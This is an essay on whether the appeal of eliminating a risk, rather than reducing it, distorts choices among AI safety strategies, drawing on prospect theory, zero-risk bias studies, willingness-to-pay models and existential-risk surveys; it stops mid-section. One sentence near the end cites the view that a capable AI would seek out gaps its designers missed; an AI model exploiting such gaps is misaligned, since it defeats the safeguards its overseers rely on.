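# Eliminating AI risk or reducing it: does the promise of certainty distort the choice of safety strategies?

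## What is a certainty premium, and why might it affect choices about AI safety?

A certainty premium is the extra value a person puts on a risk reduction because it brings the risk to zero, beyond what the size of the reduction would justify. Psychologists and economists have looked for it in insurance, vaccines, household chemicals and the clean-up of toxic waste, and they have often found it. It may matter for AI safety because some proposals are meant to eliminate a danger, by proving mathematically that an AI system is safe or by forbidding anyone to build the most powerful systems, while others would only make a disaster less likely. If people overvalue eliminating a risk, the first kind of proposal will win more support and money than its effects justify.

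People in this debate worry most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose a government faces two separate AI dangers, one with a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe and the other with a 20% chance, and it can afford to address only one. Supporters of one measure say it will eliminate the 10% danger. Supporters of another, which costs the same, say it will cut the 20% danger to 5%.

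The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, and the residual risk is the probability with it. The absolute reduction is the baseline risk minus the residual risk, or 10 percentage points for the complete measure and 15 for the partial one. The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the baseline risk, or 100% for the complete measure and 75% for the partial one. The partial measure therefore ranks higher on absolute reduction but lower on relative reduction.

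For anyone trying to avoid catastrophe, the absolute reduction in risk is what matters. If at most one of the two catastrophes can happen, their probabilities add up to a total risk of 30%. Removing the smaller danger lowers the total to 20%, while shrinking the larger one lowers it to 15%. If both options cost the same, preferring removal therefore needs some further reason. There can be good reasons, such as no longer having to guard against a danger that is gone for good. But people also tend to favour certainty in gambles for small sums of money, where such reasons hardly apply.

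### The certainty effect

The French economist Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953. In 1981 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported a version with small stakes in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. One participant in ten, picked in advance at random, played for real money. Tversky and Kahneman offered 77 students either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. The gamble is worth $36 on average, yet 78% of the students took the sure $30. Another 81 students chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% chose the chance of $45.

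The experimenters changed only the probabilities between the first pair of options and the second, dividing both by four. A person who weighs each prize by its probability has no reason to switch, however much they value the extra $15. If they prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, they should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. But in the second pair, the $30 was no longer certain. This is the certainty effect, the finding that a change between certain and merely probable affects people's choices more than an equal change between two intermediate probabilities. In Allais's example, going from a 99% chance to a 100% chance matters more to people than going from 10% to 11%.

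The sure $30 is also the only option on the list that guarantees the player some money, so these choices cannot separate a preference for certainty from a fear of winning nothing.

Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea to safety. Their theory implies that people will value reducing the probability of a harm from 1% to zero more than reducing it from 2% to 1%. They cite earlier evidence consistent with this, in which people judged an insurance policy that halves the chance of a loss to be worth less than half the price of one that eliminates that chance.

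Another group of 85 students played a two-stage game. There was a 75% chance that the game would end at the first stage with no prize. Players who survived that stage would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. Overall, the options were a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, the same pair from which most students had picked the $45. This time 74% picked the "sure" $30, almost the same share as when it really was sure. Treating an outcome as certain when it is certain only if some earlier condition holds is called pseudocertainty.

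The same thing can happen with protection. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told people about a vaccine that would lower their chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. Some read that it worked in half of cases, while others read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains of virus with identical symptoms. Although the benefit was the same, people found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one strain.

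### Zero-risk bias and the waste-site study

The certainty effect concerns one probability at a time. Zero-risk bias is the corresponding mistake across several risks, where people choose to eliminate one part of a risk when another option would reduce the total by more. The study usually cited for it is *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993), a postal survey about the American law on toxic waste sites. Most of its questions were about who should pay for the clean-up, but in one, respondents ranked three plans for two cities. Landfill leaks would cause 8 cases of cancer a year in the larger city, which had two million people, and 4 in the smaller, which had one million.

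| Plan | Larger city | Smaller city | Cancers prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both sites | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Clean the smaller site completely | 8 to 6 (or 8 to 7) | 4 to 0 | 6 (or 5) |
| Concentrate on the larger site | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

Half the respondents saw the version in which complete clean-up prevented 6 cancers, the same number as each of the other two plans. Of these respondents, 18% ranked complete clean-up best. Random ranking would have put it first a third of the time, so there is no sign here of a general preference for eliminating a risk. If anything, people seem to have preferred the other plans. The two cities had the same risk per head, four cancers a year for every million residents, so treating both sites may have looked fairer.

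The famous 42% figure comes from the other half, who saw the version in brackets. In that version, complete clean-up prevented one cancer fewer than either rival, so anyone ranking by cancers prevented had to put it last. But 42% ranked it above at least one of the plans that prevented more. Only 11% ranked it best, so the finding is weaker than "42% preferred zero risk", which is how it could easily be misremembered.

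Baron and colleagues surveyed 433 legislators, judges, chief executives of oil and chemical companies, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy. Return rates ranged from 9% among legislators to 45% among judges, and the researchers warned that the samples did not represent the groups they came from. They also warned that a postal questionnaire cannot show why people answer as they do, so any claim of bias is tentative. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, while economists and waste experts showed it least often. If this pattern holds more widely, training in weighing costs and benefits may weaken the preference for reducing a risk to zero, and some of the people who write and apply the law may be among those with the strongest preference for it.

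In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral Public HR*, Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2020) asked 495 public employees to imagine two developing countries with an epidemic and too little vaccine. Partial coverage in both countries would cut deaths from 8,000 to 4,000 in one and from 4,000 to 2,000 in the other, saving 6,000 people. Full coverage in the less affected country would prevent all deaths there but leave 7,000 in the other, saving 5,000. The second plan was chosen by 29% of participants, even though a thousand more people would die overall, while 71% correctly chose the first. Choosing between two plans gives a cleaner measure than ranking several, because participants can't hide a mild preference in the middle of a ranking. Zero-risk bias, as these studies measure it, affects only a minority of people, but a minority of that size could decide a close vote.

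Economists can measure the premium through willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Viscusi, Magat and Huber on poisoning from insect spray. Parents would pay an extra $2.38 on average to cut the risks of inhalation poisoning and child poisoning by two-thirds, and $8.09 to eliminate them. If they valued each equal reduction in risk the same, they would pay only $3.57 to eliminate both. The other $4.52, more than half of the total, would then be the premium for reaching zero. Some of it may be justified, for example because parents no longer have to worry about the spray, so $4.52 is best read as an upper estimate of the unjustified part.

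### A curve that gives extra weight to zero

In 1992 came a formula that makes it possible to work out how strong the effect should be. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, start from the idea that people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, w(p), where a strictly rational gambler would multiply it by the probability p itself. For losses they proposed:

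w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.69

If g were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With g below 1, the curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this shape to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a given change in probability counts for less the farther it is from impossibility or certainty.

For the 10% danger, raising 0.10 to the power 0.69 gives 0.204, and raising 0.90 to the same power gives 0.930. Their sum is 1.134, which becomes 1.200 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives a weight of 0.17. The same steps give weights of about 0.26 for a 20% risk and 0.11 for a 5% risk, while a zero risk has a weight of zero. The catastrophe is equally bad whichever danger causes it, so its value cancels from both sides of the comparison, leaving only the weights.

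| Measure | Baseline risk | Residual risk | Cut in percentage points | Cut in decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the smaller danger | 10% | 0% | 10 | 0.17 |
| Shrink the larger danger | 20% | 5% | 15 | 0.15 |

The smaller cut therefore gets more weight, because each percentage point that the complete measure removes counts as about 1.7 points, while each point that the partial measure removes counts as slightly less than one. A person who weighs probabilities this way would choose the complete measure, even though it leaves total risk five points higher.

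They would do so only if they looked at the two dangers separately. If they applied the curve to the government's total risk, their preference would reverse, since going from 30% to 20% cuts the weight by 0.07 and going from 30% to 15% cuts it by 0.11. The option with the lower total risk always comes out ahead, because the weight always rises with the probability. The mistake therefore depends as much on how people divide up the problem as on how they feel about reducing a risk to zero. The waste-site question invited the same division by listing the cities side by side and leaving respondents to add up the figures.

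A rival explanation, which needs no curve, is that people think in proportions. Someone who does will prefer a 100% cut to a 75% cut, just as they would prefer a 75% cut to a 50% cut, without any special feeling about zero. The opening example fits both explanations. So does the waste-site study, because the complete plan also made the largest proportional cut at any one site.

### From gambles to AI strategies

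Tversky and Kahneman estimated the curve from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who compared gambles over modest sums with sure gains and losses. For example, a 5% chance of losing $100 seemed as bad to the median student as a sure loss of $8, although the expected loss was $5. Applying the curve to human extinction is a hypothesis. The 1981 paper gives it some support by reporting certainty effects for outcomes as different as vacation trips and the loss of human lives. But the students knew the exact odds of every gamble, while estimates of AI risk are vague and experts dispute them, and Tversky and Kahneman allowed that vagueness might change the weights. The formula describes the data reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but they warned that below that range people may greatly overweight a small probability or ignore it completely.

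The strategies to which the hypothesis might apply differ a good deal in what they promise.

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which a verifier uses a model of the world to certify that an AI system meets a safety specification. These proposals are attractive because they offer a proof where other approaches offer test results, but the proof covers only what the specification and the model cover.

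A pause temporarily halts some kinds of AI development, often with conditions for ending it. A ban makes it illegal to build a class of AI systems and has no fixed end date. Campaigners for a ban usually want it to cover superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Defense in depth means using several imperfect safeguards, so that harm occurs only if they all fail. It reduces the probability of harm, but never to zero, and a single fault that defeats several safeguards can undo much of the benefit.

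When a proof or a ban does promise to eliminate a risk, the promise depends on a condition. The proof works if its specification covers everything that matters, and the ban works if nobody builds the forbidden system anyway. The two-stage game has the same structure. Students treated $30 as certain although they had only a one-in-four chance of reaching the stage where it was guaranteed. A person who reasons about AI the same way will judge a strategy as if its condition had already been met.

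In this example, the complete measure's advantage depends on people taking the word "remove" literally. Suppose the measure against the 10% danger works nine times in ten, leaving a residual risk of 1%. On the weighting curve, the cut in decision weight then falls from 0.17 to about 0.13, and the partial measure is preferred even by someone who looks at each danger separately. A residual risk of about half a percentage point is enough to cancel the advantage. The formula is not reliable at probabilities this low, so the exact break-even point means little, but it is clear enough that a small residual risk reduces the advantage.

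People may also be unusually quick to demand perfection from AI. An article in Lawfare recalls testimony to the US Congress by the head of Toyota's self-driving car unit, who said that people tolerate enormous harm from human drivers but almost none from flaws in a machine. The article argues that releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are 75% better, would save hundreds of thousands of lives. Holding out for near-zero risk can therefore do real harm. But this intolerance of machine error is weak evidence of a certainty premium, because it concerns who or what causes the harm. A person could be harsher on machines without caring especially about eliminating the last percentage point of risk.

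No published experiment seems to have asked people to choose between an AI safety strategy that eliminates one risk and one that reduces the total risk by more. The closest study tested an AI model instead of people. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the waste-site question to Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. When complete clean-up prevented fewer cancers, all 500 responses put one of the better plans first, and 98% put the complete plan last. In a reworded version with two equally costly programs, 17% of responses chose the one that reached zero, but this share depended heavily on the order of the options. It was under 1% when the zero-risk program was listed first and 34% when it was listed second. These results are useful to anyone who lets Jev make decisions, but they don't show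 how voters, officials or donors think about AI.

Researchers could test this properly without much difficulty. They would give people two AI strategies that cost the same, state the baseline and residual risks for both, and vary whether one strategy's residual risk is zero or just small. Repeating the comparison with the total risk listed beside each option would show whether the preference for zero persists when the addition is done for people.

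## When is eliminating a risk worth more than its size suggests?

Even a clean result from such an experiment would leave open whether people ought to value eliminating a risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some risk behind. The usual benchmark for judging this is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a single catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and the future is worth V if humanity survives and nothing otherwise. With a risk of p, the future has an expected value of (1 − p)V. Lowering p by one percentage point adds 0.01V, whether the risk falls from 50% to 49% or from 1% to zero.

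If eliminating a risk is worth more than its size suggests, the reason must therefore be something this formula leaves out. Of the several candidates, some make removing the last percentage point of risk worth more, but the one economists have studied most usually makes it worth less.

### What a person at risk would pay

Consider someone who faces a probability p of dying and can pay to lower it. Write L for the utility of being alive with their present wealth and D for the utility of dying and leaving that wealth behind. L′ and D′ are the extra utility of one more dollar in each case. A small cut in risk, r, moves that much probability from death to life, so the person gains r × (L − D). A small payment, m, costs them L′ per dollar if they live and D′ per dollar if they die, an expected loss of m × [(1 − p)L′ + pD′]. The most they would pay is the sum at which the loss equals the gain:

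m / r = (L − D) / [(1 − p)L′ + pD′]

The price of a unit of safety is the utility gap between life and death, divided by the expected marginal utility of money. Most people get more from an extra dollar if they live than if they die, so L′ is larger than D′. A higher baseline risk therefore lowers the expected marginal utility of money and raises the price. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the dead-anyway effect. Someone who will probably die has little use for the money, and may rationally spend nearly all of it on a small chance of a cure.

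Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the effect with Russian roulette. People tend to see more value in removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than in removing one bullet of four, as the certainty effect predicts, although both cut the risk by one sixth. A rational player should pay more in the four-bullet case. Suppose a survivor's utility is proportional to wealth and money is worthless to the dead. With four bullets, the player has a one-in-three chance of living, and removing one raises it to one in two. The player would give up a third of their wealth for that, because a one-in-two chance of keeping two thirds is worth the same as a one-in-three chance of keeping everything. With one bullet, the player would give up only a sixth.

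A similar pattern holds for whole societies in the model in *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015), where disasters strike at random and each destroys part of what people consume. Martin and Pindyck prove that halving the likelihood of a disaster is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. By their formula, a moderately risk-averse society that would give up 50% of its consumption to eliminate a disaster would give up 33% to halve its likelihood. Removing the other half is worth only 17 percentage points more, partly because each further sacrifice hurts more when a society has already given up a lot. By contrast, the insurance customers whom Tversky and Kahneman cite valued halving a risk at less than half as much as eliminating it.

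Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, show that the dead-anyway effect can reverse for people who want to provide for their families. A parent whose children depend on their wages, and who cannot buy life insurance, may value a dollar more if they die than if they live. D′ is then larger than L′, and the amount the parent would pay for a unit of safety rises as the baseline risk falls. It would therefore be rational to pay more to remove the last percentage point of risk than the first, although the amount rises gradually, with no jump at zero. This reasoning can't apply to human extinction, which leaves no heirs.

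Survey evidence does not settle which effect dominates. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges, in which people usually offered more for a risk reduction when the baseline risk was smaller. Breyer and Felder note that their theory could explain this result but do not claim that it does. People would give the same answers if they simply overweighted small risks.

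Pratt and Zeckhauser think governments should correct for the dead-anyway effect when spending public money. A dying patient's money has lost most of its value to the patient, but a government spends money raised from everyone. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before knowing how much danger they would face. If everyone is equally wealthy, people would agree to spend so that the last dollar buys the same reduction in risk wherever it goes. This returns public policy to the benchmark, in which each percentage point of risk reduction counts the same.

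### Dangers that return every century

The discussion so far has assumed that humanity faces the danger only once. If it instead faces the same risk r of existential catastrophe in every century, the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/r centuries. The wait is 10 centuries at a 10% risk and 20 at 5%, and at zero the catastrophe never comes. Each percentage point removed is therefore worth more than the one before it. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9% adds about one century, while reducing it from 2% to 1% adds fifty.

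This is a valid reason to care more about removing the last percentage points of risk than the first, but it applies only to long-lasting reductions. The table starts from a risk of 10% per century and compares measures that work for one century with measures that work forever.

| Risk per century under the measure | Average wait if the measure lasts one century | Average wait if it is permanent |
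|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 10 centuries | 10 centuries |
| 5% | 10.5 | 20 |
| 1% | 10.9 | 100 |
| 0% | 11 | no limit |

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if every century of human existence has the same value, removing all risk for one century is worth only one more century. Each percentage point of risk removed for that century adds the same value, including the last. Permanent cuts are worth more, but less than one might expect. If risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. Permanently cutting it to zero has infinite value on this model, but Thorstad knows of no proposed measure that could achieve this.

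The average wait for a catastrophe is infinite only if the total risk is zero, so eliminating one danger is not enough. Suppose AI and everything else each pose an independent 1% risk per century, which makes the average wait about 50 centuries. Halving the AI risk raises the wait to 67 centuries, and eliminating it raises the wait to 100. Removing the second half of the AI risk is therefore worth twice as much as removing the first, a sizeable but finite premium.

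It also requires an endless future. If humanity could last at most a million years, it would last about 950,000 years on average with a constant risk of 0.001% per century and the full million with no risk, so a very small risk would be almost as good as none.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make a more sweeping case for elimination in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They distinguish ordinary harm, from which a society can recover, from ruin, which is total and permanent. Someone who finds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin reasonable once has the same reason to accept it again, and after about 7,000 such gambles the chance of ruin passes 50%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

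The arithmetic holds for a risk that stays the same size but not for one that keeps shrinking, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Precipice* (2020), which the online essay *What is existential security* quotes at length. Suppose the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 90%. Ord uses the term existential security for a state in which risk is low and stays low. He calls zero "an impossible target" and warns that trying to reach it may be counter-productive. The essay adds that the risk need not shrink forever if it starts small enough. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

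Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But by this reasoning, a 50% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance would be equally bad, so a measure that reduced the risk from the first to the second would be worthless. The argument also could not help anyone choose between AI strategies unless one of them reduced the risk to exactly zero. Taleb and colleagues do allow that some risks are practically zero, such as those from natural variations of a kind that the Earth has survived for three billion years, but a new technology has no such record.

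Many people who work on existential risk think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end in lasting safety if humanity survives it. On this view, acting now matters more. Thorstad considers a measure that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the measure is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the measure is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably not reach safety anyway. Thorstad doubts that risk is likely to fall so sharply, but sets aside the possibility that AI itself might cause the fall.

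Even when the stakes are this high, in Thorstad's formula the value of a cut in this century's risk is proportional to its size, so cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly half as much as eliminating it. Someone who believes in the time of perils has good reason to value each percentage point of reduction highly, but no reason to value the last one more than the others.

A temporary measure can eliminate risk while it lasts without reducing the total risk. In the mathematical model of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), stopping science for a year delays the dangerous period by a year, and humanity must still survive it. The total risk falls only if people use the time to make the later period safer.

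### Several independent dangers

Humanity faces more than one danger at once and must survive all of them. If the dangers are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. For the government's dangers of 10% and 20% in the opening example, that is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Removing the smaller danger raises it to 80%, while cutting the larger one to 5% raises it to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The partial measure is therefore still better, by 5.5 percentage points. It would be better even if both dangers returned every century and both measures were permanent, since the average time until catastrophe would be 6.9 centuries rather than 5.

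The two dangers are linked because overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each. While the smaller danger stands at 10%, each point off the larger one adds 0.9 points to overall survival, and once the smaller danger is gone, each point adds a full point. Progress on one danger thus makes work on the other more valuable, since it is of little use to escape one catastrophe and die in another. But this effect grows steadily as the danger shrinks, with no jump at zero. If the larger danger is 20%, cutting the smaller one from 1% to zero adds 0.8 points to overall survival, just as cutting it from 10% to 9% does.

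If anything, the product rule favours working on the larger danger. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give an extreme case in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40) instead of 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). In their experiments, people gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive.

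The effect is much weaker when survival is likely. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga compared a risk with a 90% chance of survival to one with a 99% chance. A small improvement on the more dangerous risk does only 10% more good than an equal improvement on the other. For someone who thinks every risk is below 10%, adding up the percentage points is accurate enough.

All of this assumes that a catastrophe leaves no survivors. In Martin and Pindyck's model, disasters make people poorer but don't kill them, and removing one danger makes removing the next less urgent, the reverse of what happens with extinction. This is because people who expect other disasters expect to be poor, and poorer people value each remaining dollar more. In one example, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert a disaster if it faced no other, but 40% if it also faced a second. Neither this model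 nor the extinction case gives extra value to eliminating a danger completely.

### Costs, enforcement and doubtful estimates

A rational planner may choose to eliminate some dangers completely if removing the last of the risk is not unusually expensive. Martin and Pindyck examine a case in which each further reduction in risk costs about as much as the one before. The best plan then usually eliminates some dangers, leaves others alone and partly reduces at most one, because if the first reduction in a danger is worth its cost, so is the last. In a second case, the cost of each further reduction rises without limit as the risk nears zero, and the best plan never eliminates any danger. Choosing complete elimination therefore does not prove bias, and whether it is wise depends largely on how expensive it is to remove the last of the risk.

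A total ban can also be easier to enforce than a partial one. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling making this point about poison gas. A rule that allows some gas invites disputes about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". Enemies in the Second World War could settle on that rule without negotiating its details. Schelling thought each side kept to it for fear that the other would use gas in return. A total ban makes breaches easy to recognise, but it still depends on someone being willing to respond to them.

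The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how a total ban can make violations easier to identify. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the ban also covered production and flight-testing. An inspector who found even one such missile had found a violation, and didn't have to check the number of missiles against a limit.

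But the two countries still needed inspectors, and the treaty was the first in American history to let them work on Soviet soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). The two sides also argued about the range limit, since the Soviets held that one of the listed missiles had never flown as far as 500 kilometres. The ban left out missiles on ships and aircraft. From 2014, the US State Department repeatedly found Russia in violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). A legal limit of zero made cheating easier to identify, but the risk of cheating remained. Such a ban therefore deserves extra weight only for making enforcement easier, a benefit that may be large but depends on the ban being enforced.

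Eliminating a risk might also end the need to spend money guarding against it. Suppose a country spends $1 billion a year guarding against a danger. Cutting the danger from 1% to 0.1% may leave the whole bill in place, while removing it would make the spending unnecessary. This saving is a legitimate reason to prefer elimination, and it can be calculated. But the country saves the money only if people can tell that the danger has gone. If they have to keep checking, they still need to be vigilant, though in a different way.

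Finally, nobody can estimate very small risks with much confidence. Suppose engineers put the chance of catastrophe from a system at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that their analysis is mistaken and the true figure is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.51%, roughly fifty times their estimate. It would be higher still if, as some researchers argue, a capable AI would seek out gaps its designers had missed. Taleb and colleagues add that when the outcome is ruin, the evidence that would correct the estimate comes too late to help.

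A reported risk of zero is open to the same doubt, although people often take that doubt as an argument for insisting on zero. If the engineers had reported no risk, with the same 5% chance of error, the overall risk would be 0.50%. Paying extra to move the reported figure from 0.01% to zero would barely reduce the overall risk, and the money would do more good if spent on checking the analysis. The doubt does favour measures whose success people can confirm without a delicate estimate, since it is easier to be sure that a machine does not exist than that it will never fail.

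### A test for the premium

A reader who finds a complete measure attractive can replace its zero with one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, and leave everything else as it was. If the measure is still the better choice, its appeal did not depend on zero. If it suddenly looks much worse, the reader should be able to say what the last basis point changed:

- Could anyone stop paying for guards or inspections, and would they know when it was safe to stop?
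- Could inspectors enforce "none" when they could not enforce "very little"?
- Would the danger otherwise return, and would the measure last and bring the total risk close to zero?

If the answer to all of these questions is no, the premium is a bias. Any yes justifies a premium only as large as the resulting benefit. In the example of the two independent dangers, choosing removal leaves the total risk 5.5 percentage points higher. If removal also saves $1 billion a year on guards, the government should ask whether spending that money on the remaining danger could lower it by at least 5.5 points.

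## How do ordinary people value lowering the chance of human extinction?

Nobody seems to have tested directly for a certainty premium on human extinction or AI strategies. Psychologists have instead studied how bad people think extinction would be, how likely it must be before they rank it above other problems, and how they spend money when several catastrophes threaten at once. Their results provide little evidence about how people value eliminating the risk entirely, but they show that people mostly respond weakly to the size of a risk reduction. This makes a certainty premium hard to detect and easy to confuse with other habits.

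### Extinction compared with near-extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed about 2,500 people, mostly in Britain and the United States. In their first study, of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. Participants averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it.

In their main experiment, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or the one between 80% dead and everybody dead. The first difference involves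 four times as many deaths. But the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild, so anyone who cares mainly about humanity's future should find the second difference greater. The researchers describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Among the British participants who read the plain version, 23% did so. To find out why the share was so low, the researchers changed the question in four ways. In two versions, they replaced people with zebras or death with sterility, to draw attention away from the immediate victims. In the third, they reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. In the fourth, they told participants that this future would be free of war, crime and depression.

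| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the greater one, among those who gave the expected ranking.*

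All four changes raised the share in Britain. In the United States three of them clearly did, while the rise in the sterility version could have been due to chance. People seem to think first of the immediate deaths, and many answer differently once the future is mentioned. The last column comes from only 65 people, recruited partly through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Even so, their answers to the plain version differ greatly from the general public's, so the people who work on existential risk are a poor guide to how everyone else sees it.

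These results do not measure a certainty premium, because the question varies the number of deaths and leaves out probability. They also cannot show a preference for zero deaths, because the step that starts from no catastrophe is also much larger than the other step. But they do bear on one of the better arguments for paying extra to permanently remove the last of a recurring risk, which is that doing so would secure a very long future. The results suggest that most people do not consider that future unless prompted, so if the public does pay extra to reach zero, this argument is probably not the reason.

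### How likely extinction must be to come first

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) considered how likely people think extinction is, as well as how bad they think it would be. They ran five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. In one American sample of 185 people, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%. Among 143 Chinese participants it was 15%, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance. The American figure is close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 specialists that they cite.

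Participants also said how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the American sample and 40% in the Chinese one. Most participants in both samples (71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese) named a figure higher than their own estimate of the risk.

These estimates are uncertain. The American mean was 20%, four times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Coleman and colleagues warn that the wording of the question could greatly affect the answers and that many people struggle with probabilities. They mention an earlier study in which only 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. The two findings are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and still expect humanity to last much longer, but they give very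 different impressions of how worried the public is.

Someone who could not tolerate any risk of extinction would presumably rank preventing it first at any probability they took seriously. Most participants didn't, but this is only weak evidence against a general demand for zero risk, because people can rank extinction below healthcare and still pay extra for a measure that would permanently eliminate the risk. Participants in these surveys did not have to value a risk reduction of a stated size, or compare eliminating the risk with only reducing it.

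How highly people ranked reducing extinction risk also depended on how the researchers asked. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that it should be society's highest priority. The median participant wanted to spend 11% of global income on it, compared with the 2% they thought the world spends now. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

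Opinion is probably split, which that average doesn't show. The standard deviation of extinction's rank was 2.7 places, compared with about 2.3 if everyone had ranked the issues at random. A spread that wide means many people placed extinction near the top or bottom of the list and relatively few placed it in the middle. Some of the public may already care about it as much as the specialists do.

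Two experiments tested whether these priorities follow from people's beliefs about probability. In one, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it should come first. Half of them had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, which lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

This was a large change, but the answers would have had to change much more to be consistent with expected deaths. The certain loss of a city of one million people means as many expected deaths as a 0.0125% chance of losing all eight billion people alive. Judging by expected deaths alone, anyone choosing between saving a city from certain destruction and preventing human extinction should put humanity first once the risk of extinction exceeds 0.0125%. The median threshold was still 760 times higher. This is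 scope insensitivity, the tendency to value things with too little regard for their size.

Lowering the threshold also didn't change what people wanted to fund. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour a current issue such as education) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the group who had thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other experiment, with 568 Americans, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't shift priorities either. If people's priorities hardly change when they see the probabilities and stakes more clearly, an AI safety measure that reduces risk by a few percentage points more than its rival may gain little extra public support.

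### Dividing money among several catastrophes

Elga and colleagues asked participants to play the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent existential risks. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on preventing it would reduce that probability. Their task was to maximise the chance that none of the three would happen. Across three versions of the experiment, 2,072 Americans passed the attention check, and each worked through six problems from a set of 120.

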